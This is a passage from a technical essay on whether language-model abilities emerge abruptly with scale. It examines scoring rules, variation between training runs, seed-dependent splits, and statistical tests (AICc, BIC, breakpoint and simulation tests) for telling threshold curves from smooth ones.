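One advantage of loss is that it accounts for how thoroughly a model has trained. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, a 2022 study, found that models of different sizes had similar accuracy once their perplexity matched. On six tasks with abrupt improvement, accuracy rose sharply when perplexity fell below 8. A smaller model might cross the same threshold if it trained long enough to reach that perplexity, so the size at which the threshold appears may depend partly on the training budget. However, Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and others in which two models with the same perplexity behaved very differently on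 a downstream task.

Even a smooth loss curve gives an unstable threshold if the cutoff is close to the lowest loss the models can reach. Suppose loss equals a floor L∞ plus C/x^α, where x is model size, and a capability counts as present once loss falls below ε. Wang gives the crossing point as

x = (C/(ε − L∞))^(1/α).

With α = 0.34, halving the distance between the cutoff and the floor makes the threshold size 7.7 times as large.

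### Changes that stay abrupt

Some thresholds remain under continuous scores, so scoring rules don't cause all of them, although some of the counterexamples are weaker than they look. Berti and colleagues list several tasks on which performance still improved abruptly under partial credit, including identifying chemical elements, phonetic transcription and French–English translation. Their evidence for translation uses BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. But BLEU is not smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues show that it can give zero to a perfect three-word translation, because there is no four-word sequence to match.

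Better evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which followed models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters through training. On MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Wu and Lo also used a continuous score, which removed the sharp rise on a Persian question-answering task but not on MMLU or arithmetic. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment in which Gu and others trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found abrupt changes with model size even in the loss.

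In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes during the training of Pythia models of five sizes from 14M to 410M, with ten runs per size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved snapshot and the next.

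A probability is continuous, but it can still make a change look more sudden than it is. If the log-odds of the right token rise steadily from −5 to +5, the probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, with most of the increase in the middle two-fifths of that range. The study's stronger evidence comes from an intervention on attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying up to 16 of these patterns from the snapshot after the change into the one before it recovered most of the improvement, so something specific inside the model had changed as well as its score.

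These were thresholds in training time, and the effect of model size was more gradual. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average and failed less often. At 160M and 410M parameters, all ten runs learned the repetition task. Zhao and colleagues also found that runs of the same size can split into successes and failures, even under a continuous loss.

Baherwani and colleagues mainly tested one prompt at a time because a model learns to handle different prompts at slightly different times, and averaging across prompts would blur the steps together. By late 2026 the dispute had become less polarized. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

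A threshold that exists only under exact match can still matter. Hu and colleagues object that smooth improvement on another score doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score that people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a user who needs entirely correct answers gets them 12% of the time from the third model in the table and 67% of the time from the fifth.

Schaeffer and colleagues treat sharpness and unpredictability as separate parts of what people mean by emergence, and token scores can make a rise in whole-answer accuracy predictable even when it stays sharp. Someone who had tested only the three smallest models in the table would have token accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. Extending that line gives 95% for the next model, so they would correctly forecast that it gets 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of whole answers right.

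## What counts as one observation?

Forecasts like that one treat each model's score as typical of its size, but researchers usually have only one model at each size, and a second training run with a different seed might have scored differently. This doesn't matter for a claim about one released model, which only requires testing that model well. But "7B models can do this and 3B models can't" is a claim about every model that the training recipe could have produced at those sizes, so each independently trained model counts as one observation.

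Extra test questions don't add observations. Measuring one person's height a thousand times gives a very precise figure for that person but little information about the average height in their country.

### Questions and training runs

Suppose a researcher trains r models of one size and gives each of them m questions. The variance of their mean score is

σ²_run/r + σ²_question/(rm),

where σ_run is the standard deviation of true ability among training runs and σ²_question is the variance of a single answer. For a model that gets about half its answers right, a single answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so σ²_question is 2,500. If runs of the same size differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, σ²_run is 25.

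| Runs | Questions per run | Variance from runs | Variance from questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6.25 | 0.625 | 2.6 |

Ten times as many questions barely changes the standard error, while four runs halve it.

Ignoring the variance between runs can produce many false positives. Suppose a researcher compares two model sizes, with one run and 1,000 questions each, and considers only the error from the questions. A difference of 4.4 points then looks statistically significant at the 0.05 level. With the variance between runs included, the difference has to reach 14.5 points. If the two sizes were equally capable on average, this researcher would find a significant difference 55% of the time.

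The formula assumes that each run is tested on its own set of questions. Usually all the runs are tested on the same questions, some of which are hard for every model, so adding runs reduces only part of the question variance. If half of the question variance is shared across runs, the standard error with four runs is 2.8 points instead of 2.6.

### Identical recipes, opposite results

A standard deviation of 5 points suggests runs that scatter around a common average. Zhao and colleagues found that for some skills they split into two groups instead. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they trained hundreds of small networks at each size and changed only the seed. They used two tasks:

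- **Addition:** 200 networks of each size practised on numbers of up to 35 digits, then had to add 40-digit numbers.
- **Counting:** 250 networks of each size learned to list every number between two given numbers. They practised on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60.

Each addition network answered 64,000 test questions, so the choice of questions adds a standard error of at most 0.2 percentage points to its score. Yet at many sizes, some networks could handle the longer sums while others of the same size mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. The average score rose more gradually, and the share of networks that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly did too.

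The researchers also drew curves with one network per size, as an ordinary scaling study would. On the counting task, one seed gave a sudden breakthrough and another a nearly straight line. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make such a curve more meaningful, because a seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, a continuous measure. The addition networks still formed two clusters, so exact-match scoring does not cause the split.

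The addition experiments did show a real threshold, but at a smaller size than most single runs would show. Successful networks appeared suddenly at 3 layers (with 8 attention heads per layer) or at 2 heads per layer (with 6 layers), which the paper interprets as the minimum capacity for the task. On the counting task, no one-layer network, however wide, succeeded on the longer sequences, although all of them were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training.

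Hundreds of failed runs are much better evidence that a capability is absent than a single failure is. But if all 200 networks of some size fail, the true chance of success at that size could still be as high as 1.5%.

"Threshold" can mean the size at which some training runs succeed or the size at which most do. A study with one run per size can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for safety testing because some runs may already have a dangerous ability at a size where most lack it.

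Changes in the chance of success can also make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as four-layer networks became wider. The successful networks kept improving with width, but fewer networks succeeded at intermediate widths.

In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Across 80 runs per size, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. With only one run at each size, the larger network would probably have scored higher than the smaller one, but it could have scored 0%.

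The evidence from larger language models is less direct and comes from the partly reset Qwen2.5 models described earlier. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer to new random values, then retrained the 0.5B and 1.5B models 80 times for each mixture of news and MMLU questions, although an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B model. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5B models split into two groups, while the 1.5B models all scored around chance or better. The 0.5B models' loss on MMLU also showed a statistically significant split.

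However, all the retrained copies of a model inherited nearly everything from one original training run. Their differences show how much luck affects relearning a test, and eighty complete training runs might vary more or less than these copies did. Much of the split also came from whether a model gave a valid option at all.

### A step produced by luck

With one run per size, a steady rise in the chance of success can easily pass for a threshold. Suppose that the chance is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five sizes, and that a researcher trains one model at each. Four patterns form a perfect step, in which every model below some size fails (F) and every larger one passes (P):

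| Result, smallest to largest | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| F F F F P | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.085 |
| F F F P P | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.198 |
| F F P P P | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.198 |
| F P P P P | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.085 |
| Any perfect step | | 0.567 |

The researcher would therefore see a clean threshold 57% of the time, even though no size is special. In 2% of cases, all five models would pass or all five would fail. In the remaining 41%, at least one model would fail even though a smaller one passed.

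A true threshold in this range would produce a perfect step every time, so a perfect step is only about 1.8 times as likely under a true threshold as under this steady rise. A perfect step is still evidence that larger models succeed more often, which is what the ordering test tests for.

The apparent threshold would also move if someone repeated the study. If two teams each trained five models and both found a perfect step, they would place it between the same two sizes only 29% of the time. When their results disagreed, they might look for a cause in their data or methods, even though the disagreement came from the seeds. With two runs at each size, the chance that all the results form a perfect step falls to 9%.

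### How much do real training runs differ?

Training a language model repeatedly is expensive, so researchers have measured the variation between runs mostly in small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent among runs of the same size, but individual answers were less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers, models that differed only in their random seed scored about 0.5.

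Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in performance. Anyone training a single 410M model with this recipe would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting such a run. A loss spike is easy to see, but a model may fail to learn one particular skill while its overall loss looks normal. In the Qwen experiment, the training loss formed a single smooth cluster even where the MMLU results split.

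Baherwani and colleagues used these Pythia runs to study abrupt learning, and some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. Even at 410M, where all ten models solved the main example, only seven seem to have solved every example in a larger set. The step at which a model learned the task also varied between runs, so some of the models that failed might have succeeded with longer training. These results are better evidence than the Qwen experiment that complete training runs can split between success and failure, though only for simple skills in models below 1B parameters.

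On ordinary benchmarks, the variation between larger models is often smaller than the 5 points assumed earlier. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation between runs ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. They report that it was generally well below the 95% confidence interval from sampling the questions, but that interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side. Dividing by 1.96 gives a fairer comparison:

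| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On this comparison, the spread between runs is larger on five of the fourteen tests. The measured spread overstates σ_run, especially on a test as short as HumanEval, because it also includes chance variation in each model's results on individual questions.

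Other studies report both larger and smaller differences. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the starting values or data order shifts the accuracy of 1.3B models by 2 to 4 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which tested fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions, reports that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points.

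Averaging many tests can hide variation in one of them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three pairs of 3B models, with one model in each pair first trained on an artificial language of brackets. This extra training raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

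These figures mostly describe skills on which all the runs perform similarly. The spread can be much larger near a threshold, where some runs succeed and others fail, so run-to-run variation measured far from a threshold is a poor guide to the variation at one. If a fraction p of runs succeed and their average score is g points higher than that of the runs that fail, this gap alone produces a standard deviation of g√(p(1 − p)). When half the runs succeed, a 10-point gap gives the standard deviation of 5 points used above, and an 80-point gap gives 40 points.

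Training runs still differ when the data order is fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss across sets of five 300M models. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation.

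More runs at the same sizes also don't show what happens between those sizes. The fifty Pythia runs cover only five sizes, and the ten runs at 160M and ten at 410M leave performance at 250M unknown. More runs also can't correct a mistake that all the runs at one size share. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) estimates that a model ten times larger needs a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) about 0.38 times as high, if the batch size is also set to its best value. A study that uses one learning rate throughout may therefore put some sizes at a disadvantage, which would remain if the runs were repeated.

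*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), by Choshen and colleagues, recommends training more sizes instead of repeating runs at the same size, since each new size also uses a new seed. This makes sense when a smooth law connects the sizes, because the fit then averages out random variation between runs. A threshold claim can't rely on that assumption. A later section covers how to divide a budget between sizes and runs.

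### Checkpoints and other relatives

Studies often include many more models than independent training runs. Developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, as a model trains. Each Pythia run has 154 of them, so the fifty runs yield 7,700 checkpoints. If a run starts badly or misses a skill, its later checkpoints tend to share that luck. When k measurements all have correlation ρ with one another, they are worth about

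k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Thirty late checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 runs.

Checkpoints can still show when one model learned a skill, and they help in fitting smooth curves. According to *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), Choshen and colleagues found that including checkpoints made scaling-law estimates substantially more accurate than using only fully trained models.

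Repeated training runs can also show which benchmarks are noisy. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1B models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. If a benchmark's scores varied more between runs, they also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Heineman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring noise by the variation between late checkpoints, which doesn't require training more models. However, this wouldn't detect a split like the one in the addition task. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a model had learned one of their tasks, it didn't lose it again, so the late checkpoints of a successful run would all succeed even if other runs had failed.

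Models that branch from one run are also related. Ajroldi and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate and started branches at several points, lowering the rate over the last 20% of each branch's total training budget. This saves a lot of computation, but the branch that ends at 12 billion tokens shares its first 9.6 billion with the main run. Unfinished checkpoints from the main run can't simply replace these branches, because the improvement from lowering the rate depended on model size. Skipping that step could therefore change the shape of a comparison across sizes.

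Compressed models raise a similar problem. A developer can make a small model by pruning, which removes parts of a trained larger one, or by distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the larger one's outputs. The small model may have a skill because the larger one learned it, or lack a skill because compression damaged it, so its score doesn't show what an independently trained model of that size would do. The three Llama models in the capitulation study are therefore weaker evidence than three separate runs. The ordering test's probability of 1/3 assumes that each of the three was equally likely to be the one that passed, but compression alone could make the original model the most likely to pass. The base and chat versions of a model also come from one pretraining run, so counting both doubles the number of rows in a table without doubling the evidence about size.

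Different seeds may not mean separate training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports results over 30 seeds, but states explicitly that these seeds restart the curve-fitting software on the same data. Its error bars therefore show how stable the fitting procedure is, not how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

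Models in a series that mixes families may be independent, but they differ in more than size. In the test of binding capacity described earlier, a graph of just the two smallest Pythia models and the two largest Qwen2.5 models would show a clear threshold between 1.4B and 3B. But the larger Pythia models scored no higher than 6, so the apparent threshold comes from switching families. If all the small models use one recipe and all the large ones another, adding questions or seeds can't separate the effect of size from that of the recipe. A later section examines the well-known 6.7B threshold for outlier features, which also comes from a mixed series.

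Mixing can be hard to notice when a study has many tasks. Wang reanalysed data on whether models learn simple skills before the harder tasks that use them. The data covered 29 tasks and 46 links between them, but only four training trajectories from three model families. Size, recipe, checkpoint spacing and evaluation method all varied together. The simple comparison favoured the expected order on every measure. When Wang compared the skills needed for each harder task with unrelated skills, one measure changed sign and another stayed positive but small. The measure that changed sign also changed when Wang left out individual models, which is a danger with four trajectories however many tasks they cover. Wang recommends repeating training with different seeds to support claims about training, and using independent sets of tasks to support claims about a whole type of task.

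## How is a threshold curve tested against a smooth one?

Suppose each model in a size series comes from its own training run. To find out whether performance changes abruptly with size, a researcher fits two curves to the scores, one with a threshold and one without, and compares them. The usual measure of misfit is the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared distances between the models' scores and the curve. A lower RSS isn't enough to favor a curve, because extra adjustable constants nearly always bring a curve closer to the points, even if the points are only noise.

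### Five candidate curves

In the first four curves below, x is the logarithm of model size and y is the score. Each parameter count includes one for the noise variance, which measures how far the scores scatter around the curve.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bx | 3 |
| Step (a jump) | y = a below size c, y = b from c upward | 4 |
| Broken line (a kink) | y = a + bx + d × max(0, x − c) | 5 |
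| S-curve with free floor L and ceiling U | y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−k(x − c))) | 5 |
| Scaling law with one break | see below | 7 |

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the last of these, which joins power laws together smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁),

where x is now the model size itself and y is usually an error or a loss. The symbols have these meanings:

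- a is the value that y approaches as models grow without limit.
- b sets the height of the first part of the curve.
- c₀ is the steepness of the first part, on a graph where both axes are logarithmic.
- d₁ is the size at which the steepness changes.
- c₁ is the amount by which it changes.
- f₁ is how gradually it changes, with values near zero giving a sharp corner.

For models much smaller than d₁, the long bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law. For models much larger than d₁, the bracket is close to (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the steepness becomes c₀ + c₁. If the small models only guess, c₀ is zero and b is the guessing score minus a. A researcher who knows the guessing score then has five parameters to estimate instead of seven.

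Caballero and colleagues tested how well this form predicts results beyond the fitted range. It gave the most accurate predictions on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no rival form was best on more than 14% of either. This makes it a credible description of how performance scales, but a good fit doesn't establish a threshold, because the formula can produce both gentle bends and sharp corners and, with enough breaks, can fit any smooth curve.

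GPT-3's addition scores were far from a straight line but fitted an S-curve, so researchers have to test a threshold curve against a smooth curve that can bend. An S-curve approaches a step as it gets steeper, so it can always fit at least as well as a step. Researchers then have to decide whether the improvement in fit justifies the S-curve's extra parameter.

### What AICc charges for a parameter

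AICc is a score that balances fit against the number of parameters. For K models and a curve with P parameters, it is

AICc = K ln(RSS/K) + 2P + 2P(P + 1)/(K − P − 1),

and the curve with the lower score wins. The first term falls as the fit improves, the second adds two points per parameter, and the third corrects for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, curves within two points of each other have about equal support.

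The AICc correction divides by K − P − 1, where K is the number of model sizes and P is the number of fitted parameters. AICc is therefore undefined when K = P + 1, and with fewer sizes the correction turns negative and rewards extra parameters. Using AICc requires at least 6 sizes for a step, 7 for a broken line or S-curve, and 9 for the seven-parameter scaling law. Many published threshold claims rest on fewer sizes.

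Just above these minimums, the charge is enormous. The second and third terms add up to 2PK/(K − P − 1), so a broken line beats a straight line only if

RSS of the line / RSS of the broken line > exp(10/(K − 6) − 6/(K − 4)).

With 7 sizes, the right-hand side is e⁸, or about 2,980. For each curve, the table shows how many times smaller its RSS must be than the straight line's.

| Sizes | Step | Broken line or S-curve | Scaling law with one break |
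|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 148 | undefined | undefined |
| 7 | 7.4 | 2,980 | undefined |
| 8 | 3.2 | 33 | undefined |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 403 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

Suppose seven models, evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, score 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 40 and 60. The kink is easy to see, but if the scores had a little noise, a broken line would have a lower AICc than a straight line only if it typically missed the scores by less than about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling error alone is over 1 point for most scores on a 1,000-question test. If an eighth model continued the rise to 80, the broken line could typically miss by up to about 2 points and still have the lower AICc.

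AICc can also put the right curve last. Seven evenly spaced models that score 3, 0, 12, 50, 88, 100 and 97 follow an S-curve closely:

| Curve | RSS | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,186 | 49.9 | 41.8 |
| Step | 1,675 | 66.3 | 46.1 |
| S-curve | 19 | 76.8 | 16.6 |
| Broken line | 881 | 103.8 | 43.6 |

The S-curve's RSS is 64 times smaller than the line's and 90 times smaller than the step's, yet the line and the step both have a lower AICc. With so few sizes, a step can have a lower AICc than an S-curve even when one of the models scored halfway between the step's two levels. A lower AICc for the step is therefore only weak evidence that the rise is sharp, and a lower AICc for the line is no evidence that it is steady.

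Counting a breakpoint as one ordinary parameter also poses a technical problem. *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models* (Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort, 2014) shows that the derivations of AIC (AICc without the small-sample correction) and BIC assume smooth curves. Estimates of a jump's position behave differently from estimates of a slope or a level, so the same reasoning leads to different formulas for jumps. The penalties in the tables above are therefore conventions when applied to the step, even in large samples.

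### BIC and leave-one-out prediction

The last column of that table uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces both penalty terms with P ln K. BIC is stricter than AIC in large samples, but its derivation assumes a large sample, and it has no small-sample correction. With 7 sizes, a broken line beats a straight one on BIC if its RSS is just 1.74 times smaller.

Noise can easily produce a gain of that size. If the true trend is a straight line, even a broken line with a breakpoint fixed in advance would gain at least that much 16% of the time, and choosing the best-fitting breakpoint raises the rate further. For this pair of curves, BIC is stricter than AICc only with 23 or more model sizes.

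Whether the six Qwen models in *Delulu* support the supposed threshold between 0.5B and 1.5B depends on which curves are compared. The best-fitting jump does fall in that interval, with an RSS of 254, but a straight line has an RSS of 190 and one parameter fewer, so it is better on any criterion. A broken line fits better still, with an RSS of 49. AICc is undefined for a broken line with six models, but BIC favours it by 4.5 points. However, its slope falls at the breakpoint, from 13.3 points per doubling of size to 2.9, so the breakpoint marks a slowdown near 2.2B rather than the arrival of an ability.

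Researchers can also compare the curves by how well they predict scores left out of the fit. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher removes one model, fits each curve to the rest, predicts the missing score, and repeats this for every model. This method needs no fixed penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that has fitted noise tends to predict badly.

On the *Delulu* scores, the typical error (root mean square) is 9.5 points for the straight line and 13.8 for the jump, if each jump is midway between the neighbouring models. Most of this difference comes from the prediction for the 0.5B model. Without that model, the best-fitting jump moves to between 7B and 14B and predicts a score of 71% for it, but it scored 44%. A real threshold with only one model below it would lead to the same kind of error, because removing that model removes all the evidence for the threshold. The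 straight line still predicts the other five models better, but by a smaller margin.

Small samples cause two more problems for this method:

- With five models, removing one leaves four, and a broken line or S-curve has four adjustable constants apart from the noise. It can often pass through all four points exactly, whatever they are.
- If a model next to the threshold is missing, the data don't determine which side of the jump it belongs on. The prediction then depends on where the software happens to put the jump within the gap.

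A stricter test fits the curves to the smaller models and predicts the larger ones. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but a threshold curve can't do better on this test because of a threshold that none of the fitted models has reached. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that a flat stretch of a loss curve may mean that the loss has reached its floor or that it is about to fall sharply. They also note that researchers use cross-validation to choose the number of breaks in a broken scaling law, and that the usual fits come with no measure of uncertainty.

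### Why ordinary p-values are wrong

Researchers may instead test whether the broken line fits significantly better than the straight one. The standard tests assume that every parameter has a definite value even when the simpler curve is true. The breakpoint c does not, because if the slope never changes, then d = 0 in the formula for the broken line, and every value of c gives the same straight line.

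The statistician Robert Davies analysed this situation in 1977 and 1987, and it is often called the Davies problem. His later paper, *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002), extended the results to linear models with unknown noise variance.

The software tries many breakpoints and keeps the best, so it has many chances to find a pattern in noise. D'Angelo (2024), in *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies*, lists cut-offs corrected for this search, for a jump between two flat levels. With ten observations, an ordinary t-test at the 0.05 level needs a statistic of 2.31. If the researcher has chosen the best of the nine possible positions for the jump, the statistic has to reach 3.66, which corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.006.

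The problem persists in large samples. When the search for a breakpoint covers the middle 70% of the data, the large-sample cut-off for a likelihood ratio test is 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a breakpoint fixed in advance.

Economists developed sup-F tests for sudden changes in an economy. The researcher calculates an F-statistic for every allowed breakpoint, takes the largest, and compares it with the distribution the largest value would have if there were no change. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests for such problems that have the best average power (the chance of detecting a real change) in large samples.

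Vito Muggeo's score test, from 2016, avoids the search. For a kink, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of possible breakpoints, such as ten evenly spaced ones.
2. For each, write down the shape max(0, x − c), which is flat up to the breakpoint and then rises.
3. Average these shapes into one curve.
4. Test whether adding a multiple of that average curve to the straight line improves the fit.

The average curve doesn't depend on the scores, so the ordinary tables apply. If the noise variance is known, the test statistic is exactly normal, even in a small sample. According to R Documentation's *Testing for existence of one breakpoint*, the score test is more powerful than Davies's when there is one breakpoint but can be weaker when there are several. It can also lose a lot of power if the researcher estimates the noise from the straight-line fit, because a real kink inflates the estimate.

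In D'Angelo's simulations, the score test detected a jump as large as the standard deviation of the noise 43% of the time with 20 observations and 81% of the time with 50. The test based on the best split detected it 34% and 77% of the time. (The paper gives the noise as 0.3, but these rates match a standard deviation of 1.) Many reported thresholds involve jumps much larger than the noise, which are easier to detect.

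Kinks are harder to detect because the curve departs from the line only gradually. In another of D'Angelo's examples, a kink 60% of the way along the axis raises the last observation by two standard deviations of noise. With 100 observations, the score test would detect it about 75% of the time at the 0.01 level. Power also falls as the breakpoint moves towards either end of the range, which is a problem for claims based on a single model below the threshold.

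All these tests can give a significant result when the true curve is smooth. The jump test compares a step with a flat line, so a steady rise can also make it significant. D'Angelo applied it to average scores on the reading section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, and found a significant change in 2006. News reports at the time described a sharp drop, but the test alone doesn't distinguish a sharp drop from a gradual decline. The kink tests compare a broken line with a straight one, so an S-curve can make them significant too. This limitation matters more for model sizes than for many other subjects because scores usually rise with model size and eventually level off. A significant result from either kind of test therefore wouldn't establish a threshold.

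### Simulating the smooth alternative

A researcher can get a suitable p-value by simulating what would happen if the smooth curve were true:

1. Fit the smooth curve and the threshold curve to the real scores. Record the gain in fit, for example the smooth curve's RSS divided by the threshold curve's.
2. Estimate the noise, preferably from repeated training runs.
3. Make an artificial data set. At each of the sizes actually tested, take the value on the fitted smooth curve and add random noise.
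4. Fit both curves to the artificial scores, searching for the best breakpoint again from the beginning, and record the gain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Count how many artificial gains are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that number plus one, divided by the number of simulations plus one.

The search for a breakpoint in step 4 has to be as free as it was with the real scores, because reusing the original breakpoint would reintroduce the Davies problem. If the researcher also tried several scoring rules or threshold curves and reported the most striking result, the simulation has to include that selection too.

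The smooth curve should be the most plausible one, which for accuracy is usually an S-curve. A simulation based on a straight line can validly test whether accuracy rises linearly, but rejecting a straight line doesn't establish a threshold. The noise should also be realistic. If runs near the threshold split into successes and failures, as Zhao and colleagues found for small networks, bell-shaped noise would understate how often a smooth rise looks abrupt.

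The same program can estimate the study's power if the researcher simulates from the threshold curve instead and counts how often the test detects the threshold. This is most useful before training any models. In D'Angelo's example of a calculation made afterwards, from a curve fitted to 100 observations, the estimated power was 87%, with an interval from 16% to almost 100%.

Simulation can't make up for too little data. With four model sizes, an S-curve can often pass through every score, in which case a threshold curve can't fit any better. The p-value will then correctly provide no evidence of a threshold, but this doesn't mean the rise is smooth.

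Health agencies use a related method to find changes in disease trends. The National Cancer Institute's *Joinpoint Trend Analysis Software* fits lines joined at breakpoints. According to CDC's *Joinpoint trend analysis software*, the program tests the breakpoints with a Monte Carlo permutation method, which reshuffles the data instead of drawing new noise. By default, the first and last segments must each contain at least three data points. The National Cancer Institute uses a breakpoint model to calculate average annual change only when a series has more than seven points, a standard that few threshold claims about language models would meet. For shorter series, it just connects the points.

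Without such a correction, false alarms can be common even in large data sets. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many benchmarks into a single capability score and looked for accelerations over time. They fitted a broken line and counted an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. On simulated histories with no acceleration, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging changes that deserve investigation.

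### When the noise is known

Fewer model sizes are needed if repeated training runs at each size show how noisy the scores are. With one run per size, the distances between the scores and the fitted curve must be used both to estimate the noise and to judge the curve's shape. Repeated runs measure the noise separately, so those distances can be used only to judge the shape.

Suppose five evenly spaced models score 10, 10, 10, 30 and 50, and in earlier experiments the scores of same-size runs had a standard deviation of 2 points. If a curve is right, its residual sum of squares (RSS) divided by the noise variance (here 4) should follow a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of sizes minus the number of fitted constants.

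| Smooth curve | RSS | RSS divided by 4 | Cut-off at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 280 | 70 | 7.8 |
| Parabola | 22.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

Five sizes are therefore enough to reject the straight line, although AICc can't compare it with a broken line. They are not quite enough to reject the parabola. If the researcher trained four models at each size and the averages stayed the same, the variance of each average would be 1. The parabola's figure would then be 22.9, far above the cut-off, so it would be rejected too. Estimating the noise from those twenty runs, rather than knowing it beforehand, would raise the cut-off only to about 7.4.

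The five scores still don't rule out an S-curve. An S-curve with a floor of 10, a ceiling of 50 and its midpoint at the fourth model can fit all five scores as closely as we like if we make it steep enough. This is another case of perfect separation. Distinguishing the S-curve from a kink or a jump requires testing a model of a new size, close to the fourth.

Known noise also simplifies the comparison of curves. AICc includes a small-sample correction because the noise variance has to be estimated. When the variance is known, the correction drops out, and the score is the RSS divided by the noise variance, plus two points for each parameter other than the variance. A broken line then beats a straight one if it lowers the RSS by more than four times the noise variance. In the example, the RSS has to fall by more than 16, and it falls by 280. In *Admissibility of the Likelihood Ratio Test When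 a Nuisance Parameter is Present*, Andrews and Ploberger (1995) proved that the likelihood ratio test is admissible for linear regression in small samples with known noise, which means that no other test is at least as good in every case and better in some.

The noise estimate has to include variation between training runs, ideally measured near the suspected threshold. Joinpoint software accepts a separate estimate of the variation at each point, so the noise can differ along the curve.

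### What happens with more data

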